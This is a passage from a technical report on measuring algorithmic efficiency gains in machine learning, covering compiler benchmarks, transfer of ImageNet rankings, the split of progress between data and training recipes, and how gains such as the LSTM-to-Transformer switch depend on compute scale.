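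The survey also suggests that pruning helps most on inefficient architectures, and that switching to a better architecture usually helps more than pruning. VGG-16, the field's most common test case, is a large, old network, so results on it probably overstate how useful pruning would be on a modern design. The gains from pruning and from switching architectures therefore overlap, and multiplying the saving from pruning VGG-16 by the saving from replacing it counts part of the same inefficiency twice.

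### A compiler tested on more than 180 models

Software for running networks is easier to test on many networks because the networks don't have to be trained to completion. The compiler in PyTorch 2 combines many small operations into fewer, larger ones, so the chip spends less time moving data to and from memory. The PyTorch team tested it on 163 open-source models for the launch. In the paper *PyTorch 2*, Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) later tested it on more than 180 models and reported geometric mean speed-ups of 2.27× for running models and 1.41× for training them.

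The models come from three collections. The table shows the average speed-up in each on an A100 chip with 32-bit arithmetic.

| Collection | Running the model | One training step |
|---|---|---|
| TorchBench, from highly cited projects | 2.73× | 1.38× |
| Hugging Face, Transformers | 1.47× | 1.24× |
| TIMM, vision models | 2.48× | 1.38× |

Someone who benchmarked only a few vision models would have predicted a speed-up of about 2.5× for running Transformers, which is far too high. The gains in training are smaller but much more consistent, so the spread depends on whether a model is being trained or run, as well as on its architecture.

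Results for other compilers in the same test show how misleading a few models can be. ONNX Runtime made five models more than eight times faster on an ordinary processor, but it slowed down over half of the models it could run. Its average speedup was 1.06× on TorchBench and 0.64× on Hugging Face. Reporting only the five best results would have been accurate but would have suggested a much larger gain. On the same processor, a compiler called TVM sped up vision models by 1.46× on average and made Transformers about ten times slower. These averages overstate TVM's performance because they leave out the models it couldn't run, including 32 of the 46 Transformers.

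Later tests by researchers at Baidu, which develops a rival framework, found smaller gains for PyTorch's compiler. For *GraphNet*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled about 2,700 computational graphs, which record the operations in real models. On vision models that ran correctly, the average speed-up was only 1.03×. The compiler slowed 47% of those models to an average of 0.82× their original speed, which implies that it sped up the rest by an average of about 1.27×. On language models, the average speed-up was roughly 1.3×, and fewer than 5% slowed down.

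Vision models gained more than Transformers in one study and much less in the other. Li and colleagues used a different chip and a newer version of PyTorch, and Ansel and colleagues switched on several optional optimisations. Neither study varied these one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Testing a large sample of models evidently doesn't ensure that the results will hold when the hardware or settings change.

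*PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of 9,526 fragments cut from real models became slower overall when compiled. Most of these slowdowns came from a fixed delay of about 0.14 milliseconds each time the compiled code starts. This delay matters much less for a whole network than for a fragment with five operations, so the 43% figure does not apply to whole models. Without the delay, only 8% of the fragments that gave valid measurements slowed down, while 27% became at least twice as fast. Most of the remaining slowdowns were in FastViT, a family of vision models with an unusual form of attention, so a benchmark without FastViT would have missed them.

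Liu and colleagues also found that 100,000 published models contained only about 18,000 distinct graphs, since many models share an architecture and differ only in their weights. Testing a compiler on several models with the same architecture yields in effect one observation, so a count of models can greatly overstate the sample size.

The researchers also asked language models to write improvements to the compiler. With these changes, individual fragments ran up to three times as fast as with the standard compiler. But no language model achieved an average speed-up above 1× in these tests, which were published in May 2026.

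### A census of classical algorithms

In 2010, a panel of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. The panel's evidence came from one kind of problem, solving systems of linear equations. To check how typical such cases are, Sherry and Thompson (2021) compiled the survey of 113 problems mentioned at the start, published in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They took the problems from 57 textbooks and traced the successive algorithms for each through more than 1,100 research papers.

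They counted a new algorithm as progress only if it reduced the rate at which the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case. An algorithm that needs n² steps takes a trillion steps when n is a million, while one that needs n steps takes a million. The gain in that case is a million-fold, but at n = 1,000 it is only a thousand-fold. The size of the problem therefore has a large effect on the results:

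| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Gains varied enormously around the median. The 14% of problems with dramatic improvement gained more than 1,000% a year, or over elevenfold, while just under half improved little or not at all, even at large sizes. With so much variation, an estimate from five examples could give almost any rate of progress. The log-normal formula would also be unreliable, because it assumes a single cluster of gains instead of two.

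Two features of the census make neural networks look less alarming by comparison. Some problems saw no further improvement because their algorithms were already mathematically optimal. The census also ignores any improvement that leaves the growth rate unchanged, so a new algorithm that was 44 times faster at every problem size would not count as progress.

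## Keeping the networks and changing the data

Most surveys of many architectures used only one or two datasets. Radosavovic and colleagues, for example, worked out their design rules on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which both consist of ordinary photographs. A design that suits those photographs might not suit X-rays or satellite images. One way to find out is to train the same networks on several datasets and see whether the same ones perform best.

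### ImageNet networks on other images

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 other image datasets, including food, birds, cars and textures. They compared each network's ImageNet accuracy with its average accuracy on the 12 datasets. When they froze the weights learned on ImageNet and trained only a simple classifier on top, the correlation was 0.99. When they fine-tuned the networks, continuing to train all the weights on the new dataset, it was 0.96. When they trained the networks from scratch, it was 0.55.

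The first two figures look better than they would for a single dataset because averaging over 12 datasets hides a lot of variation. The networks in those two tests had also been pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. Training from scratch is a better test of the architecture alone. With that method, the correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and a statistically insignificant 0.29 on the seven smaller ones.

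Training recipes transferred less well than architectures. Four settings in Inception's usual recipe, including dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when the weights were frozen, they reduced accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst. The settings mattered much less with fine-tuning.

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) tested a much larger sample of 500 convolutional networks. They drew the networks from the design space that RegNet's designers had started from, all with a similar number of FLOPs per image, and trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between the networks' results on ImageNet and their results on each of the other datasets. For the last column,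 they cut ImageNet down to roughly as many categories as the other dataset has.

| Dataset | Categories | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Corals | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
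| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

For power lines and natural scenes, choosing a network by its ImageNet score would have been worse than choosing at random. The result for concrete means little, because almost every network was nearly perfect on that dataset. The number of categories matters, since reducing ImageNet's categories to match each dataset's number raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. Reducing the number of images while keeping all 1,000 categories helped much less.

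The negative correlations may partly reflect too little training. On power lines and natural scenes, deeper networks did worse even on the images they were trained on. As Tuggener and colleagues point out, this rules out overfitting, but the deeper networks may have needed more training. Each network was trained on at most 160,000 power-line images, counting repeats, compared with 13 million for ImageNet. Training for five times as long barely changed the rankings, but they tried this on only ten networks per dataset. Starting from ImageNet weights greatly reduced the errors on both datasets and brought the rankings closer to ImageNet's.

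In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They started from ImageNet weights and tuned each network extensively, so undertraining is a less likely explanation for their results. Among networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a ten-point gain in ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of about three points in identifying proteins in microscope images and one point in identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On the other four datasets (melanoma, eye disease, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images), the gain was half a point or less. With so few networks, none of the six correlations is clearly different from zero.

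Most networks scored above 99% on satellite images, which left little room for improvement. For eye disease, larger images, extra training data and more varied distortions of the images raised the score by at least three points, while ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50.

Fang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from the 2018 study's because the images came from different sources. All 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with their own methods, they again found a strong correlation. But similarity to ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, because the protein images look nothing like ImageNet and benefited most, while the leaf photographs look more like it and hardly benefited.

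The newer *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising animal behaviour in drone videos. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in the models' average scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. This drop is weak evidence that ImageNet has become less informative, because the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65 and correlations tend to fall when a sample covers a narrower range.

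These models differ in their training data as well as their architecture. CLIP and BioCLIP 2 use vision Transformers of the same size, but BioCLIP 2 was trained on pictures of living things. CLIP is four points better on ImageNet, and BioCLIP 2 is five points better on the ecology tasks. So changing the training data can reverse a ranking even when the architecture stays the same.

### Accuracy gains and compute savings

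None of these studies measured a compute-equivalent gain. Even if newer networks are no more accurate on a dataset, they may reach the same accuracy with less compute. In a public competition on the cassava leaves, MobileNet scored 89.4%, almost the same as EfficientNet-B4's 89.5%, with several times fewer operations per image. Hernandez and Brown's 44× gain could hold on a dataset where accuracy has stopped improving, or it could disappear, and we can't tell which from the transfer studies.

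*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) did measure compute. It compared two ways of training models on captioned images. CLIP learns to match each image with its caption, and MaMMUT also learns to write the caption. The researchers trained models of many sizes on three public datasets and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each run.

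CLIP was better at small compute budgets on all three datasets, and MaMMUT overtook it between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. On one of the datasets, DataComp, extrapolating to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs gave predicted ImageNet accuracies of 81.6% for MaMMUT and 79.6% for CLIP. At the rate CLIP improves around that budget, it would need very roughly 2.5 times the compute to reach 81.6%.

MaMMUT's advantage at large budgets therefore transferred between datasets. But all three datasets came from the web, so the result fits Fang and colleagues' suggestion that gains carry over from one web collection to another. The ranking of the datasets was less stable. DataComp was better than Re-LAION for classifying images, but no better for finding the image that matches a caption.

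### Splitting progress between data and recipes

In language modelling, the training data have changed as much as the networks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues, from experience rather than measurement, that better data have had far more effect than techniques such as QK-Norm and Muon. Epoch AI considers this plausible in its post on software progress. If efficiency rose 10× a year, it would have grown roughly a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two architectures don't seem different enough to explain that.

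In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separates the two sources. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe, which includes both the architecture and the training recipe, and one public collection of text. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections run from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered selection from a much larger web crawl). They trained small models with all 49 combinations of recipe and text.

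Their training budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and they looked for the best model size at each budget. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget suits a model with about 290 million parameters. They compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They avoided validation loss because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. To measure a gain, they calculated how much compute the newer version needed to match the older version's score at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

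| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| New model recipe only | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× |

Even the combined gain is much slower than the rate of about 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. The gain from data is 3.2 times the gain from recipes, though the difference is smaller when counted in doublings, with 3.6 from data and 1.9 from recipes.

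### Why the two gains don't multiply

The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent. If they were fully independent, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×, which matches Hernandez and Brown's figure by coincidence. The measured combined gain is only about 15×.

The claim of independence comes from a different calculation. At a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the researchers fitted the equation

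score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

to the 49 test scores, and it explained 88% of their variance. This shows that the effects roughly add up in points on the tests. It doesn't follow that the savings in compute multiply, because the conversion from points to compute depends on how fast scores rise with compute.

Suppose that with the old recipe and old data, the score rises by 8 points between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs and by another 4 between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, linearly in log compute within each range. At every budget, new data add 4 points, a new recipe adds 2, and together they add 6. With the new data alone, a model needs only 10¹⁸ FLOPs to match the old score at 10¹⁹, a gain of 10×. With the new recipe alone, it needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to match that score, a gain of √10, or about 3.2×.

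Together they add 6 points. The first 4 points allow compute to be cut to 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Below that the curve is twice as steep, so the other 2 points allow only a quarter of the next tenfold reduction. The combined gain is 10^1.25, or about 18×, instead of the product, 32×. If the curve were flatter at small budgets, as it would be if small models did little better than guessing, the combined gain could be larger than the product. The two are equal if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination.

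Because of the shortfall, data and recipes can look about equally important or very unequal, depending on which is counted first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data, counting the new data first gives 12× for data and only 15/12, or 1.25×, for the recipe. Counting the new recipe first gives 3.7× for the recipe and 15/3.7, or about 4×, for data. Someone who measured the recipe's gain on 2019 text and expected the same gain on modern text would overestimate it about threefold.

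The shortfall may have causes other than the shape of the curve. Better data and better recipes may partly fix the same weaknesses, and other combinations of improvements can also yield less than the product of their separate gains. Recipes may also help less at smaller budgets, and the new recipe matches the old score at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs on its own but at about 7 × 10¹⁷ with the new data.

Measurement error may also contribute to the gap between 15× and 44×. The reported error margins, which cover one standard deviation, put the combined gain between about 11× and 20×. If the errors are independent, the gap is a little over two standard errors. But the errors aren't independent if all three gains share a starting point. If the 2019 combination scored too low by chance, every gain would be too large, and multiplying two of them would count the error twice. To explain the whole gap, the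 baseline would have to be off by a factor of three in compute, which seems unlikely but not impossible with noisy tests.

The 88% is also weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. The equation has 12 adjustable effects besides the average, so it would explain about 25% of the variance in 49 random numbers. Correcting for this reduces the figure to 84%. Each combination in the grid was trained only once, so we can't tell how much of the remaining variance is noise and how much comes from recipes that suit particular data.

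### Evidence on how data and recipes interact

The best learning rate can depend on the training text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public text collection, and on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. The original collection produced the better model at one learning rate, but the other version did at a slightly higher rate.

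They explain the reversal with an approximation for one training step:

change in validation loss ≈ −η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the training text, g_val is the gradient on the validation text and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. At a very low learning rate, only the first term matters, and it measures how much the training text helps the model predict the validation text. As the learning rate rises, the second term grows faster than the first and can change which training text looks better.

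The effect was large enough to mislead developers who use small models to choose training data. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 versions of training data using a small model with an ordinary learning rate, and the ranking differed greatly from the one produced with a carefully tuned model with 1 billion parameters. When they trained the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95.

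In the 2019–2025 experiment, the researchers tuned the learning rate for each recipe and adjusted it for scale, but apparently did not tune it for each text collection. This probably matters little for a gap as large as 12×, but it could easily change which of two similar collections ranks higher.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for independence. The study used more than 6,000 saved snapshots of language models to examine how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, but changing the model size, the optimiser settings or the architecture (from a Transformer to Mamba, a state-space model) hardly affected it.

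This implies that two models with the same training data and the same loss should do about equally well on the tests. A recipe that lowers the loss should therefore improve test performance, whichever of these architectures it uses. (Sigmoid attention in the Tencent audit looks like an exception, if its reported scores are right.) But the study doesn't measure how much compute each recipe needs to reach a given loss, so it can't show whether gains from data and recipes multiply.

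### How the split depends on the tests

The split of the gains between data and recipes could be very different on other tests. In the 2019–2025 experiment, a collection called the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. It might have done better than OpenWebText on programming tests. The filters behind newer collections may also favour text that helps with such multiple-choice questions, in which case part of the 12× gain comes from fitting the data to the tests.

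The ranking of recipes can also change between compute budgets. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored better than GPT-2's at smaller budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, even though it had a lower validation loss on one of the newer text collections. The researchers suspect noise in the tests.

Data might account for a smaller share of the efficiency gains if they were measured by validation loss. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that better data may improve performance on tasks much more than it reduces loss. Ho and colleagues' 22,000× estimate is based on loss on standard texts, so dividing it by 12 wouldn't give the part that comes from recipes.

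Unlike tests, which become too easy, loss stays comparable over many generations of models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's main held-out text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. These figures combine the effects of compute, data and recipes. Separating these effects would take a grid like the 2019–2025 one, with every model scored on the same held-out text.

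### What small models may miss

The largest budget in the experiment was about a ten-thousandth of the 10²³ FLOPs that Gundlach and colleagues use as their frontier scale. The researchers think filtering may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it many times. On the other hand, OpenWebText's roughly 9 billion tokens were enough for these small models, but a large model would soon run out, which would make the newer and larger collections more valuable.

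The experiment also leaves out some important improvements in data. Most of the collections are selections from the same web crawl, and the researchers did not study text written by experts or by other models. The experiment therefore doesn't cover distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the training of BERT itself.

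The error margin on the estimate for recipes is probably too narrow, because the researchers tuned little besides the learning rate. They also gave every model the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and text length of 2,048 tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure any gain from better tokenisers or from methods designed for long texts. Some changes, such as Llama 3's more compact attention, mainly reduce the compute needed to run a model, which doesn't count as a saving in training compute.

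The researchers also suggest that the main value of new recipes may have been to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and many new techniques address these problems. As with Karpathy's 1989 network, an experiment of this size could show no gain from such a technique (a measured gain of 1×), even if the old recipe could not have trained a large model at all.

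## Measuring the same gain at several compute scales

Most of the gains described so far were measured on small models, while most training compute goes into large ones. To find out whether a gain is scale-invariant, researchers have to train models with both the old and the new method at several compute budgets and compare how fast each method's results improve as compute increases.

### Why one multiplier can fail

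Take an old method whose loss above the floor is aC^(−α), and a new method whose loss above the same floor is a′C^(−α′). The constants a and a′ set the height of each curve, and the scaling exponents α and α′ set how steeply it falls. The new method with compute C/f matches the old method with compute C when

a′ · (C/f)^(−α′) = a · C^(−α)

Solving for f gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

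If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every compute scale. If α is 0.8 times α′, the gain grows as C^0.2, which is about 1.6× for a tenfold increase in compute and 16× for a millionfold increase. A technique that gives a 2× gain at 10¹⁸ FLOPs would then give 32× at 10²⁴.

A gain can also shrink as compute grows. If α is 1.1 times α′, a 2× gain disappears after a 1,000-fold increase in compute. Wen and colleagues suspected this kind of decline for Muon. A method that no longer trains properly at a larger size, like HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters, has no gain at that size.

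The formula assumes that both methods approach the same floor and that neither curve bends. Most estimates from published models also assume that progress shifts the curve without changing its slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption but notes that, if it is wrong, better algorithms could improve capability much more at large compute budgets than at small ones. Testing the assumption would require comparable models trained with very different budgets, and the study leaves that test for future work.

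### Small changes to a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× estimate by experiment. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a validation loss of 5.3. They retuned the learning rate for each version.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
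|---|---|---|
| RMS Norm before each part of a layer | RMS Norm after each part | 1.87× |
| AdamW | SGD, the basic optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

They then built a "Retro" Transformer that combined older versions of four components: the normalisation, the encoding of word order, the nonlinear function and the learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× more efficient than the Retro one. Similarly, the modern Transformer was 7.9× more efficient than an LSTM, while the gains from the individual steps multiply to 21.7×.

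The 21.7× gain over the LSTM is the same 3.55× multiplied by a gain of about 6× from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, so both comparisons contain the same shortfall and the LSTM comparison isn't independent evidence.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gains are measured. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the gains for separate components come from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention that the modern Transformer would be 2.7× ahead of the Retro one if measured by individual runs. The product of the separate gains, 3.55×, is about a third higher than that, whereas it is about 2.7 times the 1.33× figure. Multiplying separate gains therefore probably does exaggerate the total, but by less than the comparison with 1.33× suggests.

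They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Similarly, replacing one part of a modern network with an older one may do more damage than replacing all the parts. This would make each newer part look more valuable than it was when researchers introduced it.

Three other improvements were hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 1.68× for better tokenisers and at most 3× for better data. Multiplied together with the 7.9×, these come to about 80×, far short of 22,000×.

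### From the LSTM to the Transformer

To see whether larger budgets could explain the difference, they trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each budget of at least 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

| Network | Scaling exponent | Constant a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
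| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

For the first and last rows, the formula gives a gain that grows as C^0.28, or 1.9× for every tenfold increase in compute. The two Transformers have similar exponents, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern version's advantage as scale-invariant. Taken literally, though, the fits imply that this advantage grows by about 10% per tenfold increase in compute, or 1.8× over six orders of magnitude.

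The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss 3.4 above the floor and 29× at a loss 2.5 above it. Only the first figure lies within the range of the LSTM experiments. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to get within 2.5 of the floor, but the largest LSTM in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷. At that budget, the fits imply a gain of about 14×.

When they extrapolate to compute budgets typical of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, they get a gain of 77×. They describe this as slightly above a 60× estimate that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but Ho and colleagues' regression with a Transformer term gave 9.6×.

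### Dividing compute between size and data

The gain from a change can also depend on scale without altering the exponent. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute (C) into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. The Chinchilla paper concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later work attributed the 2020 recommendation to small test models, how the study counted parameters, and an unsuitable learning-rate warm-up.

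Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching, taking the Chinchilla law as correct. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their formulas for the Kaplan rule imply a model with 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla formulas imply 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens. (That is more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because different fits to the Chinchilla data give different ratios.)

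By their formula, the gain falls from 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to almost nothing at 10¹⁹, then rises to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. The two rules happen to agree near 10¹⁹, so an experiment at that budget would have shown no benefit from switching.

Nobody trained models for this comparison. The comparison also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, though Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unknown for many models.

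### How the total reaches 3,360×

In the current version of the paper, the gain from the LSTM to the best methods of 2023 is 3,360×. It has three parts:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule
- 3.7× from switching to the Chinchilla rule
- about 2.6× from everything else, mostly the 2× for mixture-of-experts models

The first two account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or about 10.4 of 11.7 doublings.

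Gundlach and colleagues derived the 352× and the 3.7× from a single estimate. They trained the Retro Transformer, extrapolated its advantage over the LSTM to roughly 1,300×, and used the Chinchilla formula to divide that between the two changes. A different assumption about how developers chose model sizes would change the split but not the total. The 88% therefore depends almost entirely on the difference in slope between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer.

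The gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. If the Transformer is trained with the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match it. If the LSTM is trained with that budget instead, the Transformer could match it with about 1/230 of the compute, a gain of only 230×. The published total uses the first method, which suits the idea of effective compute but is a less natural measure of how much compute a developer would have saved.

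The total of 3,360× is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and tokenisers because estimates of their effect were so uncertain. Including them could multiply the total by up to 5, which would nearly close the gap. But the agreement would be weak evidence for either figure, because the uncertainty in the 22,000× estimate spans many orders of magnitude.

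In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total at 6,930×. That number still appears in the abstract listed by ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026. After they increased the largest LSTM from 11.2 million to 20.5 million parameters and revised the fits, their estimate of the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Kaplan-style Transformer fell from 725× to 352×.

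### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with the typical budget of its year. The series improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but by 0% when measured against an ordinary (dense) Transformer.

Both numbers describe the same models. The method never changes, but the compute budget grows by about 4× a year, which increases the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The advantage over a dense Transformer stays at 2× because the gain from mixture-of-experts is assumed to be constant. Someone who looked only at the trend against the LSTM would wrongly conclude that researchers kept finding better algorithms, when developers were only using more compute.

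Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of this effect with numbers from the first version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 with compute budgets growing as they did historically. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it would have risen 155×, doubling about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

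The 0% may be wrong, however, because the gain from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with compute. Forethought cites estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOPs from one scaling study and 20× at 10²⁰ from another, and in both studies the gain increases with compute. The two estimates disagree, but neither supports a constant 2×. Similarly, according to a comment on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, a 2025 study shows a gain of 3× when a model uses one eighth of its experts for each token and 6× when it uses one thirty-second. Those models need three to six times as much text per active parameter as dense ones, so comparing the two at the same ratio underestimates the gain.

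Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000×. The share from the LSTM and Chinchilla transitions would fall from 88% to 77%, although an even larger share would come from scale-dependent changes. These figures would still support the general conclusion about scale, but not the claim that "two innovations explain nearly everything".

### How far the LSTM curve stretches

Epoch AI objected that the first version inferred gains at 10²³ FLOPs from runs of at most 10¹⁸, five orders of magnitude smaller, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The extrapolation behind the 2023 figure is even longer for the LSTM. If a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs has a 1,300× advantage, an LSTM needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it, roughly eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiment. The slope of the LSTM's curve comes from budgets spanning a single order of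 magnitude, from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

Small errors in the slope therefore change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at its measured value. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they held the constant a fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but that test exaggerates the effect because it also changes the losses they had observed. The choice of floor affected the total much less.

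They report an uncertainty of at most ±0.001 in each exponent, much smaller than the 0.0065 in that test. But the true uncertainty is probably larger, because the fit uses many points from each training run and neighbouring points on one curve aren't independent. They also say that tuning, the floor and the dataset are likely to matter more than the fitting error.

Tuning is a particular concern. The experimenters gave both architectures the same learning-rate search, which is fair in one sense. But the Transformer's other settings come from years of work on large web datasets, while the LSTM's come from the 2017 study by Melis and colleagues, who trained small models on far less text. The experimenters removed one unsuitable setting, dropout, but there may be others that nobody has noticed.

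A setting that wastes the same share of the LSTM's compute at every size would inflate the gain without changing how fast it grows with size. The settings would create a false difference in slope only if they got worse as the LSTM grew. This is plausible, since the starting values came from models of about 10 million parameters.

The shape of the LSTM could have a similar effect. All the LSTMs in the main fit have one layer. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got a worse loss at both the smallest and largest sizes, as well as a flatter slope, so one layer was the right choice for the experiment. But extrapolating the curve to thousands of times the compute assumes an extremely wide single-layer LSTM, and a sensible designer would add layers at that scale.

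The Transformer's gain may still vary with scale. In the 25% test, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every case. The gain at 2023 budgets was probably much larger than 8×, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it was a few hundred times or tens of thousands.

Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by efficiency gains that depend on scale.

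### Do other studies find different slopes?

Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found architecture hardly affects the exponent, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) and *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which is about machine translation. They also mention theoretical work in which the exponent depends mainly on the structure of the data. If so, a better architecture would lower the curve without making it steeper, and every gain would be a constant factor.

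The two experiments mainly measured how loss falls with more training data, rather than with more compute. Two architectures could have the same data exponent but different compute exponents if one needed more computation to make the same use of extra text. The earlier results are therefore a reason for caution about the LSTM finding, but they don't directly contradict it.

The closest independent test comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict the next moments of recordings drawn from 23,000 hours of voice commands. The scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, and the loss of both approached the same floor. The LSTMs gained layers as they got wider, so their smaller exponent doesn't come from using a single layer.

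The LSTM did better than the Transformer in small models, but Droppo and Elibol expect the Transformer to overtake it as models grow. If they are right, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer would increase the compute needed for the same performance at small scales and reduce it at large ones. Measuring the multiplier only on small models would then lead to the wrong choice of architecture for large ones. However, they describe one learning-rate schedule for all their models, so some of the difference in slope could reflect how well that schedule suited each architecture.

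### Recurrent networks after the LSTM

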